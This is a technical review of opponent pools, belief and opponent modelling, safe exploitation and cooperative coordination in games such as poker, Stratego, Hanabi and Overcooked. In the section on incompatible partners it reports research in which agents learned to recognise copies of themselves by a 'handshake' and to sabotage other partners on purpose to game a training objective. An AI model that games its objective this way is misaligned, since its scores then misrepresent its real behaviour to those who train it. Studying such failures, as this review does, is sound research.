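Copying six varied teachers (the five algorithms and the rule-based bot) didn't produce a stronger agent. Before playing any league games, their student had an Elo of 1054, 101 points below the best teacher. After league training, the agents that had copied six GRPO checkpoints averaged rank 12.6 in the 50-agent tournament, compared with 20.0 for those with varied teachers. The GRPO group also took eight of the top ten places in the playoff.

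This doesn't show that varied opponents are harmful, because the two recipes had different training pools as well as different teachers, and one of the varied teachers was weak, winning only 63% of games against the random player. Agents that copied six PPO checkpoints did worse still, with an average rank of 33.2, although PPO produced the stronger teacher. Copying also preserved little of the variety. Each network had six parts, one per teacher, and combined two of them at every move, but using only the preferred part would have changed fewer than 3% of moves.

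In *Alpha-Kitten*'s 50-agent tournament, one varied-teacher agent ranked first by games won but eighth by opponents beaten. It won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest. The playoff champion won between 49% and 70% of its games against each opponent.

Among the top 20 agents, 15% of the possible trios formed a cycle in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Chance could explain some of these cycles. But in 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent won by more than the margin of error, and chance alone would produce about five such results at most.

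### Matching the pool to later opponents

Playoff rank barely correlated with success against the language models (−0.12). A developer who expects an agent to face unfamiliar players should therefore reserve some training games for fixed outside opponents and keep other outside opponents for testing. A 40% chance of training against a fixed outside opponent is a reasonable first setting, but there is no evidence that it is the best.

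If opponents will be able to study the policy and adapt to it, exploiters or PSRO are a better use of the budget. *Alpha-Kitten* didn't train any opponents to beat its finished agents, so its results don't show which training method produces the agents that are hardest to exploit.

If the developer knows roughly who the opponents will be, the pool can contain similar players in similar proportions. Suppose 30% of the callers in the bluffing game always call and the rest never do. A bettor who trains against that mixture learns to always bluff and wins 0.7 chips per hand, compared with 1/3 at equilibrium. Always bluffing remains the better choice until callers call more than two thirds of bets, so the developer's estimate can be quite far off without changing which strategy is best. The gain disappears if the callers adapt.

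## Modelling opponents whose cards and plans are hidden

Training against a varied pool gives a player practice against many kinds of opponent, but during a game the player still has to work out which kind it is facing. If the opponent holds hidden cards, the player has to guess those too, and each guess depends on the other. A bet is good evidence of a strong card only if the opponent rarely bluffs, and the player can't measure how often the opponent bluffs without knowing which bets were bluffs. Models of the hidden cards are called belief models, and models of how the opponent acts are called opponent models.

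### Two unknowns behind one bet

Suppose the caller in the bluffing game knows that the bettor either always bluffs or never bluffs, and considers the two equally likely. With two possible policies and two possible cards, there are four combinations.

| Bettor | Card | Action | Probability before the action | Probability after a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always bluffs | Strong | Bets | 1/4 | 1/3 |
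| Always bluffs | Weak | Bets | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Never bluffs | Strong | Bets | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Never bluffs | Weak | Gives up | 1/4 | 0 |

A bet rules out only the last combination. The probability that the bettor always bluffs rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the probability of a weak card falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Calling wins 2 chips a third of the time and loses 2 otherwise, for an average loss of 2/3 of a chip. Folding loses 1 chip, so calling is better.

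A caller who updates their beliefs about the card but not about the policy gets a different answer. They still assume the bettor is equally likely to be either type, so they put the chance of a weak card at 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which makes calling and folding equally good. This is a mistake because a bettor who always bluffs bets twice as often as one who never does, so the bet is itself evidence of a bluffer.

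### What a fold hides

If the caller calls and sees a weak card, the bettor must be the type that always bluffs. If the card is strong, the odds return to even, because both types bet every strong card. If the caller folds, the card stays hidden and the probability that the bettor always bluffs stays at 2/3.

Over many hands, the caller could still identify this bettor by folding every time and counting bets, because one type bets every hand and the other bets half of them. Counting fails when two policies bet equally often. Suppose one bets only strong cards and the other only weak ones. The caller should fold to the first and call the second, but a caller who always folds will never tell them apart, although a single call would be enough. Guo (2026) calls such pairs "public twins" in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*.

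Counting actions only in the hands where players show their cards is no better. Suppose an opponent who faces a bet is equally likely to have good or poor cards, calls with 80% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones, and shows the cards after every call. The revealed hands contain no folds, so the count gives a folding rate of zero for both good and poor cards. More data makes the wrong estimate look more certain. Guo proves that this kind of estimate is right only if every action the opponent takes with given cards is equally likely to lead to a reveal.

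The remedy is to measure calls as a share of all hands dealt. Good hands make up 50% of deals, and calls with good hands make up 40%, so the opponent calls with 80% of good hands and folds the other 20%. This works only if the opponent's cards are revealed after every call. If the opponent can call now and fold later, the cards behind some calls stay hidden, and the player has to choose actions that keep the opponent in until the reveal.

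*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) explains why hidden cards make opponents harder to model. When everything is visible, a player can keep a counter for each of the opponent's decisions, but with hidden cards the player doesn't know which counter to increase. The paper reports that existing methods fail to model opponents accurately even in small two-player games where the opponent's strategy never changes.

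### The pool as a list of suspects

An opponent pool makes the calculation in the table possible in larger games, because each stored network can give the probability of any action with any hand. Write wₖ for the prior probability of checkpoint k, and P(h) for the chance that the opponent holds hand h, given the player's own cards. After the opponent has taken actions a₁, a₂ and so on, the probability of each combination of checkpoint and hand is proportional to

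wₖ P(h) πₖ(a₁ | h) πₖ(a₂ | h) …,

where each factor πₖ also depends on the public actions so far. Adding up over hands gives the probability of each checkpoint, and adding up over checkpoints gives the probability of each hand. When the next hand begins, the player keeps the probabilities for the checkpoints and starts again on the cards. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible two-card hands, so a pool of 20 checkpoints needs at most 26,520 of these products.

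The calculation fails if the real opponent isn't on the list. Suppose the caller considers only a bettor who never bluffs and one who always bluffs, but is facing one who bluffs a third of the time. A revealed bluff rules out the never-bluffer, and the first hand the bettor gives up instead of bluffing rules out the always-bluffer, so both candidates now have probability zero. Mixing a little random play into each stored policy prevents this, but the caller can still only find the policy closest to the opponent's.

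In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that a player's predictions of future play converge to the truth if the prior contains a "grain of truth", which means roughly that it doesn't rule out what really happens. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) describes this theorem and extends this line of work to language-model agents. The resulting guarantee is little help in poker because it assumes that every player sees every action and excludes games like rock-paper-scissors that have no deterministic equilibrium.

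### A belief network trained on self-play

Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces, so no program can list them all. Ataraxos instead uses a belief network to predict the identities of hidden pieces. After self-play training ended, Sokota and colleagues generated new games with the final policy and trained the network on every position in them. The program controls both sides in self-play, so the true identity of each hidden piece is available as a training label.

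The network's input is the position as one player sees it, including which pieces have moved, made threats or retreated. It predicts the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time, and each prediction takes the earlier ones into account because one piece's identity limits what the others can be. An army has only one flag, for example, so if the flag is in one corner it can't be in the other.

During a match, Ataraxos chooses each move in four steps:

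1. The belief network generates possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, with likelier ones coming up more often.
2. For each legal move, the program plays out continuations from these arrangements, using its own policy for both sides. It plays about 1,000 continuations in total, each 40 moves long.
3. It averages its estimates of the resulting positions to get a value for each move.
4. It shifts its usual move probabilities towards the better moves, but only a limited distance, and draws a move from the result.

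Ataraxos had an Elo of 2218 with this search and 2095 with the policy alone. When Sokota and colleagues replaced the learned beliefs with those that would be correct for an opponent who plays at random, the Elo was 2148. Learned beliefs therefore seem to account for more than half of the gain from search, although the margins of error of the two search results overlap slightly.

Limiting the shift in the fourth step mattered far more. Without the pull towards the usual policy, the Elo fell to 1733, well below the Elo without search. Sokota and colleagues attribute this to the search exploiting quirks of the program's own policy that other opponents don't share.

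Ataraxos's beliefs have the same limitation because they assume an opponent who plays like Ataraxos. The network infers hidden pieces but not which policy moved them. To help it cope with positions that unfamiliar players such as humans might reach, Sokota and colleagues used dropout at a rate of 0.2, which randomly switches off about a fifth of the affected units at any time during training. This makes the network less likely to rely on a few narrow clues, but the network can't learn from it what the same move means when a different player makes it. The published ablations don't isolate the effect of dropout.

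### Learning from the other player's point of view

*Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) introduced local information agent modelling (LIAM), partly to identify the other agent's policy. An encoder with a memory takes in only what the player has seen and done, and condenses it into a short list of numbers. During training, a decoder uses those numbers to reconstruct what the other agent is currently seeing and doing, and the training program scores the reconstruction against the other agent's actual observations and actions. During play, the player's policy uses the encoder's numbers and its own current observation, without the decoder.

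In one test game, two agents must each walk to a landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour, and they have to communicate through messages with no fixed meaning. In one episode, the learner was red. It began with no information about its colour, and by the seventh step it had wrongly inferred that it was blue and started walking to the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages and observing how the other agent reacted, and after the tenth step it turned towards the red landmark. Across episodes, the model identified both its own colour and the other agent's action more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

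Papoudakis and colleagues also tested LIAM in a food-gathering game and a chase game, with ten fixed policies for the other agents in each. They compared it with a policy that had memory but no explicit model of the other agents, and with one that could see those agents' observations and actions during play. In all three games, LIAM's results were closer to those of the policy with full access.

Another method predicted which of the ten policies was playing. It performed nearly as well as LIAM in the colour game, where the policies used clearly different messages, but did worse in the other two games because it couldn't tell the policies apart. A policy's identity can also be the wrong thing to predict, since the player needs to know what the opponent will do next.

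These tests used the same ten policies as training, so they don't show how LIAM performs with policies it hasn't encountered in training. The method also needs the other agent's actions to affect what the learner observes. Otherwise, the encoder can learn only an average over the possible opponents.

### Memory without an explicit model

The simplest alternative is to give the policy a memory and let it learn whatever helps it win. If the memory carries over between hands, a poker policy that trains against a pool can learn to call more often after it has seen a bluff, without computing a probability that the opponent is a bluffer. In the experiments by Papoudakis and colleagues, the policy with only a memory did worse than LIAM, but unlike LIAM, it never saw the other agents' observations during training.

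Developers can also add prediction tasks that help the memory keep useful information. *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) adds them to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and uses it to search ahead. Haile trained the network to predict the winner and the players' final ranking in Skyjo, a card game in which each player tries to finish with the lowest total from a grid of mostly face-down cards. The modified program won only 36% of its games against ordinary MuZero after 125 training iterations but 75.3% after 1,000, so an early comparison would have led a developer to drop the better program.

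The evidence that SkyNet learned about hidden cards is weak. Haile used a linear formula to predict the total of each player's face-down cards from the network's internal state. It explained only 17% of the variation in the opponent's total and 8% in the player's own. With ordinary MuZero, the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Skyjo also avoids the problem of inferring an opponent's cards and policy together, because players can't see their own face-down cards, so their moves reveal nothing about those cards.

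Both programs drew 70% of their self-play opponents from the current policy and 30% from stored checkpoints, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pool helped.

### Predicting the opponent's replies during search

A program that searches ahead needs an assumption about how the opponent will reply. Expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo's successors, alternates between using search to find better moves and training a network to imitate them. Its search normally assumes that the opponent will play like the network. *BRExIt* (Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers, 2022) instead uses an opponent model at every point in the search where the opponent moves.

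The search uses the opponent model as a starting suggestion. It first explores the replies that the model predicts are likely, then gives more weight to the replies that work for the opponent as results accumulate. Fixing the opponent's replies to the model's predictions instead produces a more precise but brittle counter-strategy. If the model predicts that the opponent will miss a winning reply, the search will not guard against it.

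Hernandez and colleagues did 280 training runs in Connect Four against fixed opponents. When the search used the opponents' true policies, a run had a more than 97% chance of beating a run of ordinary expert iteration. With learned opponent models, the figure was about 90%. When the network was trained to predict the opponent but the search didn't use its predictions, ordinary expert iteration won the comparison 80% of the time.

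Learning from the opponent's full action probabilities was rarely better than learning from the moves alone, which is encouraging because real opponents reveal only their moves. But this result comes from Connect Four, which has no hidden information. In poker, the search would first have to draw the opponent's policy and hand together from the player's beliefs, then use that policy for the opponent's replies. If it drew them separately, it might pair a weak hand with a policy that would never have bet with it.

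### Why a model needs varied opponents

A belief model learns what each action means from the players in its training games. If the bettor in those games never bluffs, the network learns that a bet always means a strong card. It learns that one bet in four is a bluff if the bettor plays the equilibrium strategy, and that half of bets are bluffs if the bettor always bluffs. Each network is accurate on its own training data. But a caller who uses the first network against a bettor who always bluffs will fold every hand and lose 1 chip each time, while calling every bet would break even.

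Sokota and colleagues saw a similar effect in Stratego when they replaced the learned starting arrangements with random ones in one training run, and the program's improvement levelled off. They blame this partly on the weak arrangements and partly on poor estimates of opponents' pieces, since real opponents don't arrange their pieces at random.

Jing and colleagues ran the most direct test of varied training opponents. They trained a group of six policies for 25 rounds, rewarding both strength and distinct styles of play, and selected 30 of the resulting 150 policies as training opponents. For comparison, they wrote 30 scripted opponents and trained another 30 in separate self-play runs with the same total amount of training. They trained five kinds of agent on each set and tested them for 900 episodes in each of three games: a chase, a food-gathering game and the cooking game Overcooked.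 The opponent changed every ten episodes without warning. Some test opponents came from the training set, and others were new, with three levels of strength.

The varied set generally produced the best results, especially against new opponents. Removing either the reward for strength or the reward for style generally made results worse, so weak opponents with unusual habits were not enough. Larger sets, up to 42 opponents, usually helped too.

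Several opponent-modelling methods did better in training than an agent with no opponent model, but worse against new opponents. An agent can play worse with a model that confidently misidentifies its opponent than with no model. The exception was the team's own method, a transformer that reads part of the opponent's previous episode and imitates the best responses to the training opponents. It beat the agent without a model both in training and against new opponents.

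That method uses the opponent's observations as well as its actions. In poker, this would mean seeing the opponent's cards after every hand, including the folded ones. The study is good evidence for training on varied policies, but it doesn't address hands where a fold keeps the opponent's cards hidden. Its opponents also never learned during a match, and Jing and colleagues expect their agents to struggle against opponents that do.

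### Exploiting an opponent without becoming exploitable

*StratFormer* (2026), on a poker agent that adapts to its opponents, warns that a best response to an opponent model can become highly exploitable if the model is wrong. In the bluffing game, a caller who assumes that the bettor always bluffs should call every bet. A bettor who never bluffs wins 1/2 chip per hand against this caller, instead of the equilibrium 1/3.

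Safe exploitation limits this risk. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe the usual goal as profiting from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. In a single hand of the bluffing game, calling two thirds of bets is the only strategy with that guarantee, so the caller has to accept some risk to profit from an opponent who bluffs at the wrong rate.

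If the caller will accept an extra average loss of at most ρ per hand in the worst case, it can raise its calling rate from 2/3 to at most 2/3 + 2ρ against a bettor who seems to bluff too much.

| Accepted risk ρ | Calling rate | Loss per hand if the bettor always bluffs | Worst-case loss per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0.233 | 0.383 |
| 0.10 | 87% | 0.133 | 0.433 |
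| 1/6 | 100% | 0 | 0.500 |

If the caller is right about the bettor, calling more often saves two chips for each chip risked, but calling less often against a bettor who seems never to bluff saves only half a chip for each chip risked. A caller should therefore want stronger evidence to fold more often than to call more often.

In large games, nobody knows the exact equilibrium, so a program's normal strategy falls short of the game's value in the worst case. Jeary and Turrini use the worst-case result of the program's own strategy as the baseline instead of the game's value. If a caller's approximate equilibrium calls 70% of bets, it can lose up to 0.35 chips per hand, so this rule lets it call anywhere between 65% and 70%. The guarantee is weaker, but a program can use it without solving the game.

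Guo applies the same kind of limit to gathering information. A player may want to see an opponent's cards more often than normal play allows, but doing so lowers the player's worst-case result. Guo calculates how often a player can reach a chosen decision of the opponent's without going below a guaranteed average result. Accepting more risk raises this rate, with diminishing returns. In the bluffing game, the caller already sees the card after two thirds of bets at no extra risk, and could see it after every bet by accepting a risk of 1/6.

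As long as the player chooses only among strategies that meet the limit, its average result can't fall below the guaranteed floor, even if its opponent model is wrong or the opponent changes tactics. In those cases, the player may miss out on the extra winnings. Identifying the opponent's strategy is harder, and Guo's method for doing so assumes that the opponent doesn't adapt while the player collects data.

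Guo tested the method in simulated poker against an opponent who folded too often in the last betting round. After a million hands, the gain the player could guarantee from this mistake was 0.692, compared with 0.485 when it used only public actions. In a separate test with public twins, the method detected the difference in all 30 simulated runs and raised no false alarms in the control runs. A million hands are easy to simulate, but few human opponents will play that many, let alone without changing their strategy.

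### Winning without a good model of the opponent

A player can improve its results without learning to predict its opponent well. *Beyond Successful Play* (October 2026) tested this with language models in a repeated hide-and-seek game. In each round, each player chooses one of two places. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. The opponents were programs that learn during a match, so the researchers knew each opponent's exact beliefs and its probability of choosing each place.

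Fine-tuning on good moves raised the average result of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, from −13.5 to +2.3 points per 50-round match as seeker, and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. In a separate test, fine-tuned models had to predict the opponent's next choice and report what the opponent believed. On both questions, they were less accurate than if they had always answered 50%.

The two results are compatible because the best move depends only on which choice is more likely. If the hider will choose the left spot 55% of the time, a seeker who predicts 51% and one who predicts 99% will both go left. A model can also do well by spotting a simple habit. One version of Qwen averaged more than 33 points per match in both roles against an opponent that repeated winning choices and changed losing ones. However, it lost on average to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model.

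The researchers then trained Qwen to predict the opponent's action probabilities directly. Its forecasts were good when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings, with an average squared error of 0.012, but the error rose to 0.052 when the model had to infer these from earlier rounds. Omitting the description from half the training examples reduced the error by about a third compared with always including it, but made forecasts worse for the simplest type of learning opponent.

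GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap, choosing the best action in 66.7% of test decisions when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's beliefs and in 96.3% when the researchers supplied the correct beliefs. It could use a good opponent model but often failed to build one. The comparison covers only 54 decisions from six matches, and newer models may do better. The game has only two actions and no cards, so it tests whether a model can infer an opponent's plans, but not plans and cards together.

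Developers with an opponent pool can check their own models in the same way, because the stored networks supply the true action probabilities. They can set aside some checkpoints, preferably from other training runs, and compare the model's forecasts with what those checkpoints do. In a card game, they should score the forecasts separately for each hidden hand, since a model can correctly predict how often an opponent bets but be wrong about which cards it bets with.

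## Training with varied partners in cooperative games

When players share a reward, self-play has no incentive to cycle through strategies, because any change that helps one player helps both. Instead, each training run collapses onto its own conventions, so two copies of a policy score highly together but fail with unfamiliar partners. Cross-play, which pairs policies from separate runs, reveals this failure. A pool of late checkpoints from one run won't fix it, because they mostly share the same conventions.

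Hanabi is the standard test with hidden information. Players see every hand but their own and work together to build five coloured piles in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. A player can point out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one rank, but each hint uses a shared token. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) explains that there are too few tokens to identify every card this way, so players also have to convey information through their choice of action. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) cites an early experiment in which independently trained agents scored 20 to 22 in self-play and 0 to 5 with one another.

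### One hint with two meanings

Suppose Alice can see Bob's only card, which is equally likely to be playable or useless. She can hint its colour or its rank, but Bob can't tell from either fact alone whether the card is playable. The pair earns 1 point if Bob plays a playable card or discards a useless one, and loses 1 point otherwise.

One training run might settle on "colour means play, rank means discard" and another on the reverse. Both earn 1 point every time in self-play. But if Alice comes from the first run and Bob from the second, he will discard a playable card when she hints its colour. They lose a point every time. If half of all runs settle on each convention, the average score in cross-play is 0.

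Now suppose Alice can give both hints, which identifies the card but lowers the score by 0.4 points. Giving both earns 0.6 with any partner who knows the rules. Self-play doesn't learn to do this because a private code earns 1, and the training reward doesn't reflect that the code will fail with strangers.

Bob has to infer both his card and Alice's convention from her hint, just as the caller in the bluffing game has to infer the bettor's card and policy from a bet. If he thinks she uses the first convention with probability p, then after a colour hint the card is playable with probability p. Playing it earns 2p − 1 on average, and discarding it earns 1 − 2p. If Bob is certain of the wrong convention, he earns less than the 0 he would get by ignoring the hint.

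Misreading a partner often does more harm than misreading a skilled opponent. A partner tries to make each action as informative as possible, so a misreading can turn a perfect result into the worst one. In the bluffing game, a caller who misjudges an equilibrium bettor's bluffing rate loses nothing extra. A caller who distrusts their model of the bettor can also fall back on the equilibrium strategy and still get the value of the game, whereas if Bob falls back on ignoring single hints, he gives up everything he could gain from them.

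### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained agents to deliver soups in Overcooked. Both players see the whole kitchen, so only the partner's plans are hidden. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. Save each one at the start of training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end.
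2. Freeze these 96 policies and train a new agent to do as well as possible with partners drawn from them at random.

Partners from separate runs follow different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. Checkpoints saved at different stages of training vary in skill, and the oldest stand in for beginners.

The table shows the average number of soups delivered with three kinds of test partner. In the last column, the pool had only final checkpoints, but their networks varied in size and memory.

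| Test partner | All checkpoints | Final only | Final only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Including early checkpoints in the pool improved results with untrained partners, which is unsurprising because the full pool contained similar ones. It also more than doubled deliveries with the partner that imitated human players. Removing the early checkpoints cut the pool from 96 policies to 32, so some of the drop in performance without them may come from having fewer partners. Adding varied networks to the full pool did not improve results further.

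In a trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups, and participants preferred it to agents trained by self-play, in a group, or with a model of human players. Removing past checkpoints reduced deliveries in this trial too. Strouse and colleagues observed that people rarely moved, which is unusual for fully trained self-play partners but common in a pool that includes early checkpoints. The agent trained with a human model relied on little data (half of a set of five recordings per kitchen), so the trial doesn't show that human data is unnecessary.

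More training runs with the same reward can't produce a partner whose preferences differ from that reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which onion soup is the most efficient choice, so every agent in the pool makes it. When a human wants to make tomato soup instead, the agent trained with that pool through fictitious co-play spoils the plan. A developer could add partners with other preferences by changing their rewards, as Oh and colleagues did to create fighting styles.

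### Maximum-entropy populations

Zhao and colleagues tried to get more variety from a smaller pool of five agents by using the population-entropy bonus described earlier, which rewarded each agent more for actions that the group rarely took.

They then trained a final agent with saved versions of the five, favouring partners with whom it scored badly. They ranked partners from easiest to hardest and made the chance of drawing each one proportional to its rank raised to a power β. With three partners and β = 1, the probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Using ranks instead of scores keeps one partner with very low scores from taking up nearly all the games.

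When paired with an imitation of human players, the final agent outscored its rivals in all five kitchens, and removing either the bonus or the priority for hard partners made it worse. In a trial with real people, it did better on average than fictitious co-play and about as well as a second human. But Zhao and colleagues gave fictitious co-play only ten agents, compared with 32 in the original study. Fictitious co-play had already improved when its pool grew from five agents to ten, so it might have matched the final agent with 32.

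Fictitious co-play and maximum-entropy training have both done badly in *OvercookedV2* (2025), which hides part of the game from each player. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports average cross-play scores ranging from 1 to 46 for fictitious co-play and from 1 to 83 for maximum-entropy training across six kitchens. Ordinary self-play agents scored 145 to 195 with copies of themselves but only −81 to 40 in cross-play.

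These tests pair two final agents. Each learned to adapt to frozen partners and never practised with another agent like itself. Fictitious co-play agents scored only 22 to 95 even when paired with copies of themselves. They might do better with a partner who sticks to one plan, but the results give no reason to expect the success in the original Overcooked to carry over to games with hidden information.

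### Incompatible partners and sabotage

Separate runs can settle on the same convention by chance. In the hint game, all three of three runs would do so a quarter of the time. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) describes LIPO, a method that avoids this by training agents to score well with themselves and badly with each other. In the hint game, two such agents can minimise their cross-play score by adopting opposite conventions.

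Agents trained to score poorly with each other can also do so by sabotage. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* that such agents learned to detect whether they were playing with a copy of themselves and, if not, played unplayable cards on purpose. Agents can recognise a copy by a "handshake", such as an opening move with no other use. Two agents could thus share the same hint convention and still score −1 together. Training with a saboteur teaches a learner nothing about other conventions, because no interpretation of the hints would help.

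Cui and colleagues proposed a remedy called ADVERSITY, which trains a new agent to differ from an existing one. At each move, the program randomly chooses whether the new agent's partner is its own copy or the existing agent, and reverses the reward if the partner is the existing agent. It also redraws the hidden cards to fit what the new agent has seen and how the chosen partner is assumed to have played. The new agent sees the same history either way, so it can't sabotage only the games with the existing agent.

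According to *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, this remedy suits Hanabi, where many deals can lead to the same observations, but not games where some observations arise only when playing with a stranger. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) objects more broadly that the remedies in both papers still select agents that give up a little of their own score to ruin everyone else's, even in a game with a single decision, where no handshake is possible.

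*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) trains teammates to maximise the learner's regret, the gap between the best score anyone could get with that teammate and the learner's score. It also adds λ times that best score to the teammate's objective. Setting λ = 3 guarantees that the teammate's best possible score is at least three quarters of the way from the worst score a teammate could produce with the learner to the best score any team could reach.

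A teammate can meet that standard and still sabotage any game that reaches a state its ideal partner would not have led to. Wang and colleagues apply the objective from every state reached in training, not just from the start. Their agents played better with unfamiliar teammates than earlier methods did in Overcooked and a food-gathering game, but both games let players see the full state.

Requiring partners to be incompatible can also leave gaps in the pool. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives an example in which teammates must meet at one of four corners. A pool that covers two corners twice gets a higher LIPO score than one that covers all four, however much weight the developer puts on low cross-play.

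### Avoiding private conventions without a pool

Other-play removes the reward for arbitrary conventions by randomly relabelling interchangeable parts of the game. In the hint game, the program would swap the two hints for one player in half of the training games. A private code would then score 1 in half the games and −1 in the other half, averaging 0, so the agents would learn to give both hints and score 0.6. In Hanabi, the interchangeable parts are the five colours. The developer has to know these symmetries in advance, and relabelling may still leave several incompatible strategies.

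Off-belief learning changes how agents interpret past actions. In ordinary self-play, Alice may happen to hint colour more often when Bob's card is playable. Bob learns to play after a colour hint, and the reward reinforces her habit until it becomes a convention. Off-belief learning prevents this by treating earlier actions as if a random player had chosen them. It redraws the hidden cards on that assumption and trains on what would happen next. A single hint then leaves Bob's card equally likely to be playable or useless, so he gains nothing by acting on it, but giving both hints still works. Later rounds of training replace the random player with the policy from the previous round, so conventions develop from the facts in the hints.

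A large entropy bonus can be enough without varied partners. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) proved in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that with a large enough bonus, exact policy-gradient learning without neural networks reaches the same policy from every starting point. They then trained PPO agents for Hanabi and tested them with each agent always choosing its most likely action. The table shows average scores for an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and for a larger one, which was 0.05 with two to four players and 0.08 with five.

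| Players | Self-play, small bonus | Cross-play, small bonus | Self-play, large bonus | Cross-play, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the larger entropy bonus lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points and raised the cross-play score by 9 points. One PPO run took more than 40 hours, compared with more than 240 for off-belief learning, which scored 24.30 in cross-play. As in competitive games, developers should therefore try a larger entropy bonus before building a pool.

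The method fails when good play needs a reliable partner. Suppose Alice sees a cat or a dog and can either signal with a light or give up points to show Bob the animal. A correct guess by Bob earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and either player can end the game for 1 point. If showing the animal uses up 3 points, high-entropy agents learn to do it and earn 7. If it uses up 8, a correct guess would still leave 2, but Bob plays too randomly during training to make the risk worthwhile, so Alice learns to end the game. Forkel and colleagues saw a similar failure in Yokai, a cooperative memory game with hidden cards. Cross-play scores matched self-play scores only when the bonus was so large that the agents learned very little.

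Cross-play between runs of the same program might also miss differences between programs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested this for other-play in Yokai, using 11 versions of the training code. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so testing within one version was adequate in that case. However, all 11 versions used the same method, so the comparison didn't cover partners that learn differently, such as humans.

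### Hanabi scores with human-like partners

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained bots on human Hanabi games as repeatable substitutes for human partners. Chirra and colleagues used these bots and Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows conventions published by a group of human players. They also had language models write complete Hanabi policies as computer programs. Each model had two hours to test and revise its program in self-play and was told to prepare for independently written partners. Some models also received the published conventions. The table shows two-player scores.

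| Policy | Self-play | Cross-play | Human-trained bots | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, small entropy bonus | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| PPO, large entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
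| PPO guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The large entropy bonus made agents from separate runs almost perfectly compatible with each other, but they played no better with human-like partners. A high cross-play score may only mean that all the agents have learned the same unusual conventions. Developers who want an agent to play with people need to test it with people, or at least with bots based on human play.

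Combining self-play with written conventions produced the policy that played best with both kinds of bot. Chirra and colleagues trained it by PPO with a large entropy bonus and a penalty for departing from the program's choices, which makes it regularised self-play with a program as the reference. The policy scored higher with Will-Hanabi than the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi scored with a copy of itself. That result depends on an agreement about conventions before the game, so it is weaker evidence of how the policy would play with complete strangers.

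*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) paired two agents trained with human data with human partners. The agents did better than human experts when paired with a range of unfamiliar players, but experts did better than the agents when paired with other experts.

### Language models as partners

Language models can also invent conventions that their partners don't share. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models on a version of the cat-and-dog game in which showing the animal guarantees 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog and called that the natural convention. Renaming the signals or translating the rules into German changed how often several models chose the safe option. In a small version of Hanabi, many failures occurred because only one player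 assumed that every hinted card should be played.

A short written rule against arbitrary conventions led the models to show the animal consistently. The same rule made them too cautious in games where they could have worked out a convention during play. Hayler and colleagues consider this the lesser problem, since playing safe loses some reward, while relying on a mistaken convention can lose all of it.

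The programs in Chirra and colleagues' study coordinated much better. In *OvercookedV2*, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged between 130 and 218 points in cross-play across the six kitchens, and programs by different leading models also worked well together. The use of newer models explains only part of this, because Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol chose to show the animal far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Being able to test and revise a program also seems to matter, since Chirra and colleagues found evidence in an ablation that models needed this to get consistently high cross-play scores.

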